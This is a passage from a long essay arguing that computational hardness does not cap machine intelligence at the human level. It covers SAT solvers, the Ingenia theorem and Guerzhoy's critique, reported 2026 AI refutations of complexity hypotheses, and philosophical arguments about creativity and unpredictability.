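Few people need such a guarantee. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and programs called SAT solvers regularly solve formulas far too large to search exhaustively. Gwern cites a planning problem from the AIRPORT benchmark that becomes a formula with 417,476 true-or-false variables and 92.9 million clauses. The number of possible assignments of values to those variables has more than 125,000 digits, yet a solver finished the problem within the time limit of an ordinary test.

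Solvers succeed because practical formulas have a lot of structure. If one switch means "this aircraft is on the runway at noon", turning it on forces thousands of others off. The solver follows these consequences until it reaches a contradiction, then adds a clause that stops it from repeating the mistake. Each clause can rule out an enormous number of settings.

Naam also mentions protein folding, because some versions of it are exponentially hard. The AI system AlphaFold 2 has since predicted the shapes of many proteins accurately by learning from known structures. It doesn't solve the general problem, but natural proteins are not a random sample of possible molecules, because most of them have to fold reliably for the organism to function.

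In cryptography, on the other hand, typical cases are meant to be hard. A cipher with a 128-bit key has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible keys, and a machine that tried a billion billion every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Unless someone finds a flaw in the cipher, a superhuman machine can't break it any more than a person can. But spies seldom attack good ciphers directly. Gwern lists ways the American National Security Agency has got round them, such as stealing keys, planting bugs in hardware and exploiting errors in software. A machine good at finding such errors could read many secrets without solving any intractable problem.

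### What speed is worth

Statements about exponential growth leave out how long each step takes. Suppose a person needs ten seconds to test one setting of a 3-SAT formula. In an eight-hour day they can test 2,880, enough to cover every setting of 11 switches. A computer that tests a billion settings a second can cover every setting of 44 switches in the same eight hours. That is four times as many switches, on the kind of problem where speed helps least. If the running time grew as $n^2$, the same speed advantage would let the computer handle problems 100,000 times larger.

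Naam uses $n^2$ growth to argue that self-improvement would stall. If designing a mind of intelligence $n$ takes $n^2$ units of ability, a machine twice as intelligent as its designers can make something only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$ times as intelligent as they are, or about 70% as intelligent as the machine itself. Gwern replies that the machine could copy itself to produce one that is equally intelligent. The calculation also assumes a fixed computing budget, but a machine or its owner could buy more chips. Rising costs could still slow the process, as they do in other research, but machines might go well past the human level first.

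### Games and proofs

Chess is a good test of whether computational hardness puts human performance near the limit. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play on an $n \times n$ board takes time exponential in $n$, and their proof doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about P and NP. Yet chess engines beat every human on the ordinary eight-by-eight board. The theorem doesn't apply directly to that board because it describes how computing time grows as boards get larger without limit. It also concerns perfect play, which neither people nor engines achieve.

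Gwern points out that Myhrvold's own examples count against his argument. Myhrvold mentions that machines already play chess and Go at a superhuman level, but both games are hard in the same sense that was supposed to keep machines from surpassing mathematicians.

The same has since happened in mathematics. Deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most $n$ symbols is NP-complete, so a proof that is quick to check may still be slow to find. AI systems nevertheless settled hundreds of open problems in 2026. They had no fast method for proving all theorems, but they only needed to be better than people at finding proofs of some interesting ones.

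### How much a small lead can matter

A machine that solved only slightly larger problems than people could still end up far ahead of them. Suppose a delivery company has £100 million in revenue, £3 million in profit and a £60 million transport bill. Cutting that bill by 2% would save £1.2 million and raise profit by 40%. Competition would eventually force the company to pass some of this saving on to customers, but a rival that couldn't match it might go out of business before then.

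Small differences also build up over long tasks. If a project has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a planner who errs on 2% of steps succeeds 13% of the time, while one who errs on 1% succeeds 37%. But real projects usually allow some mistakes to be corrected, which narrows the gap.

Gwern claims that any one of these objections destroys the argument from hardness. That is true if the argument is meant to prove that machines can never have more than a small overall advantage, but the claim is too strong for individual tasks. Breaking a good cipher by brute force is infeasible for everyone, and there is little left to gain from better routes around Sweden. A sceptic could still argue that some essential step in drug design or AI research has a similar limit, but would have to show it for that step.

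### A proof that learning cannot work?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) have tried to do this for building a human-like mind. Their paper, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offers a proof that learning from data cannot produce human-like AI in a feasible amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. She draws examples from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Each example pairs a situation $s$, described in $n$ bits, with something a person might do in it. Her task is to find a program $A$, no longer than some limit $K$, such that

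$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \geq \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n)$$

Here $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours and $B_s$ is the set of those a person might show in situation $s$, so the fraction is the success rate of a random choice. The margin $\varepsilon(n)$ can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. If 10 of 1,000 behaviours are human-like and $n = 100$, a random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and with a margin of $1/n^2$ the program would need to succeed 1.01% of the time. Dr Ingenia's method may fail on most attempts, provided its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast either.

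Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning, and their "Ingenia theorem" states that it is intractable. The proof relies on the intractability of another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input to that problem is a set of $n$-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which is true. Van Rooij and colleagues take the intractability of Perfect-vs-Chance from Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022), which proved that learning efficient programs is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

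Suppose now that Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could use it on any Perfect-vs-Chance problem as follows:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
2. Run the learning method many times and test each resulting program on new examples.
3. Keep the most accurate program. If it clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect", and otherwise answer "chance".

The learning method will almost certainly find a program that does better than chance in one of its runs if a perfect program exists, and it can't find one otherwise. So a fast learning method would quickly solve a problem that is supposed to be intractable, and van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists.

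They conclude from this that existing AI systems are "decoys" that go wrong in exponentially many situations, and that anyone who finds them human-like has not tested them critically enough. They also argue that building language, reasoning and perception separately would not help, because putting the parts together quickly would require solving the same intractable problem.

The theorem's very low bar makes these consequences hard to believe. A program that guessed at random from 100,000 words would get the next word of a human text right once in 100,000 tries. Language models are right far more often, which should be impossible if the theorem applied to ordinary human writing at this scale. Van Rooij and colleagues would answer that human situations are unbounded and that success on familiar ones proves little. Models still fail on questions that people find easy, but nobody has shown that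 their failures grow in the way the theorem would require.

### What the proof leaves out

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the mistake to the symbol $\mathcal{D}$, which stands for the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Dr Ingenia's task but can be any distribution that a computer can sample from in polynomial time in the proof. The proof therefore shows that no fast method learns from every such distribution, which researchers already believed, but doesn't show that human behaviour is hard to learn from.

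Michael Guerzhoy points out that the mathematics is not specific to people, so the same proof would imply that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection that neural networks have classified well since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture is darker or lighter than medium grey. He compares the error to calling a particular satisfiability problem hard because the general problem is NP-complete. If every clause in the particular problem contains only two switches, a computer can solve it quickly.

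A hidden-parity puzzle shows how much the difficulty of learning depends on the match between the learning method and the data. Somebody secretly picks some of 100 switches, and each example is labelled according to whether an odd number of the picked switches are on. *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted* discusses such puzzles. A guess that is wrong about even one switch agrees with the labels only half the time, so a method that improves its guesses gradually cannot tell when it is close. But if the labels contain no errors, each example is also an equation, and a program that uses algebra can usually find the secret from slightly more than 100 of them. Guerzhoy makes the general point about inductive biases, the assumptions built into a learning method. Image-recognition networks work well partly because their design suits natural images. A proof that human-like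 AI is computationally infeasible would have to rule out any design that suits human behaviour equally well.

The main available defence of the argument is that it does restrict $\mathcal{D}$ to distributions that can be sampled in polynomial time. Guerzhoy answers that this still admits distributions no human would produce, such as the output of a cryptographic scrambling function. People can compute such functions with pencil and paper, so human behaviour might include the hard cases, but the written steps would then be part of the data and could make learning easier. If the data left out a secret key that the person used, nobody could learn to predict the results, and that failure would have little to do with intelligence.

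Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that learning from human data is feasible. His critique appeared in 2026 in the journal that had published the theorem. Van Rooij and Olivia Guest repeated their conclusion in an article that year, but its main text doesn't address his objection.

Their argument is stronger against the claim that human-level AI is *inevitable*. No known learning method is guaranteed to succeed, and the theorem is a reason to doubt that a fully general guarantee is possible. But engineers can succeed without a guarantee, as the makers of SAT solvers have.

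### Brains face the same problems

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from human origins. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If no physical process can feasibly do that unless P equals NP, then either P equals NP or people are the result of an exponentially unlikely accident. A third possibility is that evolution succeeded because it had billions of years and only had to produce brains of a limited size, which an asymptotic bound doesn't forbid. This doesn't help the sceptics, because AI developers don't need to build arbitrarily complex minds either.

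Hardness also limits what brains can do once they exist. A person with 100 uncertain yes-or-no beliefs would have to consider up to $2^{100}$ combinations to reason about them perfectly. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues note in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations* (2014) that critics often reject models of people as ideal reasoners because the calculations would be intractable. People evidently get by with shortcuts, and nothing in complexity theory implies that machines can't use better ones. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a passage that Gwern quotes, writes that machines would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us.

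Differences between animals suggest that better shortcuts and bigger brains can matter a great deal. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's. Gwern thinks each additional neuron probably brought diminishing returns, yet humans can do far more than cats, including travel to the moon. Both species faced the same NP-complete problems, and that didn't keep their abilities close together. Neuron counts are a crude measure, though, since elephants have three times as many as people.

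Hardness alone therefore can't limit machines to the human level. Researchers could prove that the Swedish tour was the shortest possible because their map defined exactly what counted as better. Nobody has a comparable bound for designing a drug or running a company.

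## How secure are the hardness assumptions?

Håstad's theorem rules out fast algorithms that guarantee good approximate answers to 3-SAT only if P and NP are different, which nobody has proved. Most of the limits people cite in this debate depend on a similar condition, because researchers rarely know how to prove that a problem has no fast algorithm. Instead they make a hardness assumption, which is an unproved statement that no algorithm can solve some well-studied problem faster than a given rate. They then show that a fast algorithm for other problems would contradict the assumption.

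The main evidence for a hardness assumption is usually that many able people have looked for a faster algorithm and failed. Their failure may be weak evidence about what machines can find. In October 2026, AI systems refuted three of the most widely used assumptions within three weeks. That autumn they also proved several old conjectures that certain problems are hard.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

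Even if P and NP are different, 3-SAT might have an algorithm far faster than trying all $2^n$ settings of $n$ switches. The best algorithm known in August 2026 took about $1.307^n$ (or $2^{0.386n}$) steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026). For 100 switches, that is about $4 \times 10^{11}$ steps instead of $10^{30}$.

Over many years, researchers had lowered the constant $c$ in the roughly $2^{cn}$ steps that algorithms take to solve 3-SAT formulas with $n$ variables. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that $c$ cannot be brought arbitrarily close to zero. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that, for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula in $O(2^{\varepsilon n})$ steps. Hundreds of other limits depend on this hypothesis.

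On 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved the hypothesis. Both models had found algorithms with a running time of

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

The algorithms count the settings that satisfy a formula, which also shows whether any exist. The $O$ leaves out a constant factor, so the exponent is at most some fixed multiple of $n$ times the fraction $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$. This fraction tends to zero as $n$ grows, so the exponent eventually falls below $\varepsilon n$ for every $\varepsilon > 0$. But the fraction shrinks very slowly. With natural logarithms, it is 0.71 for a million switches, 0.38 for $10^{80}$ and 0.16 for $10^{1000}$.

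### Counting with a dial

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's two methods with an example. If 100 switches formed two groups of 50 and no clause mentioned switches from both, a computer could count the settings that satisfy each group's clauses and multiply the two counts. It would try $2 \times 2^{50}$ settings instead of $2^{100}$. Hard formulas don't split like this, because their clauses connect all the switches.

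OpenAI's algorithm therefore adds a parameter, $T$, that changes which variables appear in some of the clauses. At $T = 0$ the formula is the original one, and at certain other values it nearly separates into small groups. The total is a polynomial in $T$, so a computer can determine the polynomial from the values of $T$ where counting is easier, then evaluate it at $T = 0$.

Dias and Lima give an example with three switches and two clauses:

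$$(x \lor y) \land (y \lor z)$$

Five of the eight settings satisfy both clauses. Replacing $y$ in the second clause with the blend $(1-T)y + Tz$ changes the total to $5 - 2T$. At $T = 1$ the second clause depends only on $z$, so the two clauses share no variables and their counts can be multiplied. Three settings of $x$ and $y$ satisfy the first clause and one setting of $z$ satisfies the second, so the total is $3 \times 1 = 3$. The line has a slope of $-2$, so going back from $T = 1$ to $T = 0$ adds 2 and gives the correct count of 5.

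No dial position cuts every link in a large formula, so the algorithm uses a few summaries of each group, such as how many of its switches are on, and tries every combination of summaries. Smaller groups take less time to count but need more summaries, and finding the slopes takes extra time. The best compromise saves only a little time. OpenAI got the running time above from its second method, which combines small tables of numbers along a network.

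Anthropic's algorithm also works on a network of tables. It merges groups of tables level by level (Majdoddin, 2026, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*). Each level squares the number of tables and, with the best components available, divides the exponent by about $\sqrt{2}$. Halving the exponent therefore takes two levels, which raises the number of tables to its fourth power. Reducing the exponent tenfold takes about seven levels, which raises the number of tables to roughly its 100th power.

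### When the new algorithms start to win

The crossover point is the input size at which an asymptotically faster algorithm starts to beat the best older one. Ruhollah Majdoddin calculated this point for Anthropic's algorithm, then improved the algorithm and recalculated the point.

| Formulas | Crossover for the original | Crossover after improvements |
|---|---|---|
| As many clauses as variables | $2^{33{,}858}$ clauses | $2^{420}$ clauses |
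| Any 3-SAT formula (estimates) | $2^{2.2 \times 10^{12}}$ variables | $2^{8.6 \times 10^{9}}$ variables |

The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$, or $2^{266}$, atoms. If each atom stored one clause, a formula with $2^{420}$ clauses would fill about $2 \times 10^{46}$ such universes. In the general case, just writing the number of variables in binary would take more than a gigabyte.

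These figures come from the running times that the proofs guarantee, and an algorithm can run faster than its guarantee. But a tighter analysis won't close the gap, because Majdoddin shows that no amount of tuning can make an algorithm of the same general type as Anthropic's beat the older ones on all 3-SAT formulas with fewer than about $2^{6000}$ variables.

OpenAI's algorithm is of a different type, and its crossover point is even higher, at an estimated $2^{4.4 \times 10^{10}}$ clauses in the easier case. Dias and Lima conclude that for any formula anyone could write down, at least if it has no more than a few clauses per variable, OpenAI's proof guarantees no gain over trying every setting of the variables. Another approach might give a practical speed-up, but nobody has found one.

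Impagliazzo told AFP, in an interview published by The Standard, that the result would have no immediate consequences for almost anyone except "me and my friends". He expected improvements to follow, which might eventually produce better tools for analysing scientific data. He also said the result does not threaten security, though later extensions might require stronger encryption.

He was less cheerful about how it happened, and would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the reasoning and whose hand he could shake. Paturi was surprised but thought the research built around the hypothesis would not simply disappear. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted ETH for years, felt vindicated. Experts had never all believed the assumption, even though many of them used it.

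### Falling back on an older hypothesis

Paturi seems to be right about the research. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026), Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, who call themselves the MIT Hardness Group, rebuild many of the old limits on a weaker assumption that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. Their Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) is that, for every fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, no algorithm solves satisfiability problems of length $L$ in

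$$O\big(2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}\big)$$

steps. For 3-SAT, this means that nobody can cut the exponent from $n$ to $n^{0.99}$, or to any other fixed power below 1. The new algorithms don't come close to that. They divide the exponent by a little less than $\sqrt{\log n}$, and $n^{0.01}$ eventually outgrows that.

The travelling salesman problem shows how a limit can survive when SH replaces ETH. Researchers can turn a 3-SAT formula of size $s$, counting variables and clauses, into a flat map with about $s^2$ places. If they could find the shortest tour of $n$ places on such a map in $2^{n^{0.49}}$ steps, they could solve the formula in about $2^{(s^2)^{0.49}} = 2^{s^{0.98}}$ steps, which SH rules out. ETH rules out every exponent that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$, while SH rules out $n^{0.49}$, $n^{0.499}$ and so on, but not $\sqrt{n}/\log n$.

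SH loses some finer distinctions because it can't separate an exponent of $k \log k$ from one of $k$. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recovers several of these distinctions using another standard assumption, which concerns how hard it is to find $k$ points in a network that are all linked to one another.

SH is also unproved, and Brunner and colleagues discuss which still weaker hypotheses could replace it if it fails. Breaking SH would take a much larger algorithmic improvement than the October ones, which is some reason to trust SH more. It has also gone unrefuted since 1990, though ETH had gone unrefuted for 27 years.

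### The value of 0.0008

Three weeks before ETH was refuted, an internal Anthropic model had refuted two assumptions about much easier problems. The first, 3SUM, asks whether any three numbers in a list of $n$ add up to zero. The textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps. The second, all-pairs shortest paths, asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of $n$ points. Classical methods take about $n^3$ steps. Decades of work had brought only slight gains, so researchers assumed that nobody could lower either exponent.

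Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, give algorithms with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a trillion numbers, ignoring constants, the new 3SUM algorithm takes

$$\frac{(10^{12})^{1.9992}}{(10^{12})^{2}} = 10^{-0.0096} \approx 0.978$$

times as many steps as the old one, a saving of about 2%. At a billion steps a second, the old method would need about 32 million years and the new one about 31 million. Halving the work would take a list of about $10^{376}$ numbers. Any extra overhead in the new algorithm could easily wipe out the gain at practical sizes.

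How Claude found the saving matters more for the comparison with people. Researchers already knew how to turn both problems into a question about triangles in networks, which amounts to computing selected entries of a product of two matrices. They had meant this conversion as evidence that the triangle question was hard. Claude took a matrix multiplication algorithm that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and left out the operations needed only for unwanted entries. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algorithms and failed. They simplified and strengthened Claude's method, and Claude checked the main results in Lean.

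The algebra had been available for more than 40 years, and the links between the problems had been known for several years. People had been stuck because they had not found the right combination. Anyone who had cited the 3SUM hypothesis as a limit on machines would have mistaken a limit on human algorithm designers for a limit on machines.

The links between problems also made the assumptions less independent than they looked. Many problems seemed hard because a fast algorithm for any of them would also have solved 3SUM or shortest paths quickly. Once the triangle question had a faster algorithm, the same links produced faster algorithms for many other problems, including comparing tree-shaped structures such as folded RNA.

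### Hardness that machines proved

AI systems have made other limits more secure. Scott Aaronson reports in his blog post *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (2026) that OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a Lean version. The conjecture states that even when some assignment satisfies 99% of a system of simple equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard. Many limits on approximate answers follow from the conjecture, and these now depend only on P and NP being different.

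On 23 November both companies published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains it with two formulas for a two-by-two matrix, the determinant $ad - bc$ and the permanent $ad + bc$. For a 13-by-13 matrix, both expand into more than six billion terms, but a shortcut taught in algebra courses finds the determinant with fewer than a thousand multiplications. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Any circuit that computes it by adding and multiplying needs a number of steps that grows faster than every polynomial in the size of the matrix.

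That is a firm limit for both humans and machines, but it doesn't determine how long any particular calculation takes. The best-known general formula for the permanent takes roughly $n2^n$ steps. For a 13-by-13 matrix, that is about 106,000 steps, which take a laptop a fraction of a second. The theorem would also allow a method that took $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps. This grows faster than any polynomial, but at $n = 100$ it is about $2 \times 10^{13}$ steps, or less than six hours at a billion steps a second.

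The next day OpenAI published an upper limit on the number of steps needed to multiply matrices, which accounts for most of the computation in today's AI models. The school method needs about $n^3$ steps for two $n$-by-$n$ matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to 2.81, and by 2024 others had reduced it to 2.371. Many researchers hoped that it could get arbitrarily close to 2, which is the lowest possible value because the answer has $n^2$ entries. In October OpenAI lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, for matrices of complex numbers. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof that works in every number system with the usual four operations.

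The November paper proves that 9/4 is the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), any method needs at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. The proof uses another task, checking several lists for repeated entries. A lower exponent would allow circuits for that task to be smaller than the known minimum. The Lean version covers methods that never divide. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, mentions a rival claim by mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that the exponent is 2, which is hard to reconcile with the Lean proof.

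For matrices small enough to check by hand, the new limit is very loose. For $n = 4$, it guarantees only that at least 12 multiplications are needed. The best method Kasanmascheff cites, which Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve found in 2025, uses 48, and the theorem doesn't settle whether 47 would be enough.

### Where P versus NP stands

None of these results settles P versus NP, which the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed as unsolved in early December, according to Eurasia Review. Valiant's conjecture is the algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, but an ordinary program can do things that an arithmetic circuit can't, such as read the individual digits of a number, and this might allow a shortcut.

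In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, June 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow predicted that nobody, "man or machine, separately or working together", would settle whether P equals NP in his lifetime. A fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem could work by calculating apparently unrelated numbers that happen to reveal the answer, without searching for solutions. A proof that P and NP differ must rule out every such method, and Fortnow saw no viable approach to doing so.

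One reader objected that Turing ruled out infinitely many programs at once when he proved that no program can solve the halting problem. Another replied that Turing's result was easier to prove because it places no limit on running time. That reply has some merit, since researchers have known for decades that Turing's style of argument can't settle P versus NP by itself.

Fortnow also wrote of a "huge chasm" between the unit distance problem, which AI had just solved, and the Clay prize problems. AI systems have since helped to settle two of the prize problems, which undermines that argument. His point about the lack of an approach has held up better, although it is weaker than it was in June. In October Aaronson took some comfort that P ≠ NP was not on OpenAI's list of results, "surely not for lack of trying". Root.cz reports that after the November proofs he wrote that he felt for the first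 time that a proof might not be far away. РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that Varun Kanade of Oxford also thinks the new results could bring a proof closer, but probably not without further new ideas.

A result in OpenAI's matrix paper gives some idea of how far researchers are from proving P ≠ NP. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Williams and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed a new limit on ordinary digital circuits in one step of the proof. A circuit that checks a list of $n$ items for duplicates needs at least $n(\log n)^a$ logic gates, for some positive constant $a$. Since the early 1970s, the best limits for comparable problems had grown only in proportion to $n$. The Lean proof doesn't fully cover this step, so specialists still have to confirm it. Even if they do, a proof of P ≠ NP by this route would need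 a limit that outgrows every fixed power of $n$.

A proof that P ≠ NP would remove the condition from Håstad's theorem and many others like it, but it would not make any schedule or delivery route harder to find than it is today. A proof that P = NP could matter just as little in practice. An algorithm that solved an NP-complete problem in $n^{100}$ steps would prove it, but would need $10^{100}$ steps for an input of size ten.

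## Is creative work too unpredictable for machines?

Even a practical algorithm for every NP-complete problem would help only with tasks whose answers a computer can check, and nobody has written a program that can check whether a novel is good. Many people expect creative work to stay with humans because it is unpredictable. This can mean any of three claims, which need separate answers: that a machine can never surprise its makers, that nobody can foresee a new idea, or that nobody can tell which books and songs will succeed.

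### Can a machine do only what it is told?

Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed, had "no pretensions to originate anything" (quoted in Turing, 1950, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*). She thought it could do only what people knew how to order it to do. On this view, machines are too predictable to be creative.

Turing replied that Lovelace's lack of evidence for originality in the machines she knew about doesn't show that no machine could have it. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any later digital machine, including one capable of originality, if such a machine is possible.

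Some people restate the objection by saying that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work was more than the growth of a seed planted by a teacher. He preferred the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise, because he could test it. Machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought the claim rested on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. If that were true, mathematicians who knew the axioms would have nothing left to prove.

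Turing had also written a small program that took one sixteen-digit number and returned another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict a new one. But nobody would call those outputs creative, and dice surprise people too, so surprising people can't be enough to make something creative.

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Boden (2009) says that a creative idea must be valuable as well as new, and describes three ways to reach one. People can combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as Macbeth does when he describes sleep as someone knitting up a torn sleeve. They can explore what an existing style or theory allows, which is how most professional artists and scientists spend their time. Or they can transform the rules, as Friedrich von Kekulé did when he proposed a ring structure for benzene. Chemists could not have considered a ring while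 they assumed that carbon molecules were strings.

Programs were good at exploring long before language models. The painter Harold Cohen spent decades developing AARON, a program that draws and colours pictures. He called himself a first-class colourist and AARON a world-class one. Although Cohen had written the rules, AARON chose colour schemes he admitted he wouldn't have had the courage to use.

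A program that follows rules can still achieve transformation, because its rules can include instructions for changing other rules. Critics answered that such a program could improve its existing sensors but never acquire a new kind. Boden describes a counterexample from the University of Sussex, where researchers were using an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the best results, to design an oscillator in real hardware. They ended up with a primitive radio receiver that picked up signals from a nearby computer monitor. The receiver worked partly because somebody had left a soldering iron plugged in, so the researchers couldn't count on repeating the result.

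In 2009 Boden thought combination was the hardest of her three kinds of creativity for machines, though the easiest for people. Any program can pair ideas at random, but recognizing why knitting is a good metaphor for sleep also requires knowing that people mend sleeves and that sleep eases a troubled mind. Language models have since acquired a great deal of such knowledge from human writing, so this obstacle is now much smaller. The unit distance proof of May 2026 largely combined known tools. Mathematicians are still arguing over whether the Riemann proof transformed anything, and Boden's scheme may not settle the question, because she accepts that there is no sharp line between exploring a set of rules and changing it.

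### Predicting the wheel

Karl Popper argued that nobody can foretell history, as theories such as Marx's claim to do, because new ideas are unpredictable. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, he reasoned, and nobody can predict scientifically how knowledge will grow (McDonough, 2021, *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*). Thomas Malthus, for example, forecast mass starvation because he couldn't know what people would later learn about producing food.

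The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the claim about knowledge in his 1981 book *After Virtue*. Somebody in the Stone Age predicts that the wheel will arrive within ten years, and a listener asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and has thereby invented the wheel. The argument has three steps:

1. To predict an invention in detail, a forecaster must say what it is and how it works.
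2. Anyone who can say that has already had the idea.
3. So nobody can predict an idea in detail before somebody has it.

The wheel example only concerns predicting an invention in detail. People can predict that somebody will cure a disease without knowing how, and for more than 160 years mathematicians knew exactly what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have to establish. They could also guess, however badly, when one might arrive. Popper accepted that economists can sometimes predict what will happen under precisely stated conditions. MacIntyre had concluded in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972) that the social sciences could never produce scientific explanations, but that is a much stronger claim than the wheel example supports.

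It also doesn't show that a machine can't have new ideas. Whoever invented the wheel did so without predicting it first, and a machine doesn't have to predict its ideas either. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper applied the limit to both human scientists and calculating machines, since neither can predict its own future results. The second step also counts against the view that a machine could predict inventions but never make them, because a machine that predicted an invention in detail would have invented it.

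### Choices that people cannot foresee

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) applies similar reasoning to machines that are already smarter than any person. If someone could accurately predict all of such a machine's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the machine, which contradicts the starting assumption. So people can't consistently predict exactly what the machine will do, even if they know its goals.

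The proof does not account for tools. A beginner who runs a copy of a chess engine on identical settings can predict the engine's moves without being good at chess. Roman Yampolskiy could fairly answer that the beginner is relying on the engine's intelligence. The word "consistently" also matters, since anyone can predict a move when the rules allow only one.

Outcomes are often easier to predict than actions. The developers of Deep Blue and AlphaZero didn't know which moves their programs would make, but they knew the programs would play to win. Yampolskiy quotes Bostrom's suggestion that competing superintelligent agents would still behave in economically rational ways and Michael Nielsen's point that the laws of physics rule out some futures.

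If the argument is sound, the machine's choices are unpredictable because it is better than the person trying to predict them, so this kind of unpredictability can't keep machines below the human level.

### Are explanations different from predictions?

A more serious objection, from the physicist David Deutsch, is that creating an explanation is a different kind of activity from making a prediction. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he imagines an oracle that can predict the result of any experiment but can't explain anything. The oracle could tell engineers that their spaceship would explode on take-off, but they would still have to work out why and design a better one.

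Deutsch gave a more everyday example in a 2012 essay, *Creative Blocks*. He had seen the year begin with "19" thousands of times, until one day it began with "20". He wasn't surprised, because he understood how calendars work, but somebody who merely extended the pattern would have expected another "19". Deutsch concludes that machines won't learn to create explanations just by getting better at extending patterns. He thinks a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does, so he doesn't consider this a permanent limit, but he thinks nobody yet knows how to write the program.

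I think the best reply is that engineers with an oracle could propose thousands of spaceships, ask it about each, and then vary the designs that came closest to working. The oracle wouldn't design anything, but its judgments would make the search possible. In *Machine Guessing I*, Miller defends a version of Popper's philosophy in which the rationality of science lies entirely in how people criticise and improve their guesses. On that view, it shouldn't matter much whether a guess came from a person or a machine, although Miller thinks machine learning sheds little light on how scientific knowledge develops.

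The unit distance result is also hard to reconcile with Deutsch's view. Most people who had worked on Erdős's conjecture believed it, so a model that only continued the pattern of their writing should have produced text supporting it. Instead, the model found a counterexample. Deutsch could answer that Erdős supplied the question, and that settling a question is not the same as explaining something. A much better test would be whether a machine could notice a question in physics that nobody had asked and answer it with a new theory.

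### Hits and luck

A machine that can produce good ideas may still be unable to predict which will succeed. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts studied this problem in Music Lab, an online experiment they reported in 2006. The 14,341 participants, most of them from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the others among eight separate "worlds", which all started with no downloads. These participants also saw how many times earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song.

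The eight worlds produced different charts, so quality alone didn't determine success. The song "Lockdown" ranked 26th among people who couldn't see the download counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. Seeing the counts also widened the gap between popular and unpopular songs. Quality still mattered, because the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. A song in the top five on quality had about an even chance of finishing in a world's top five.

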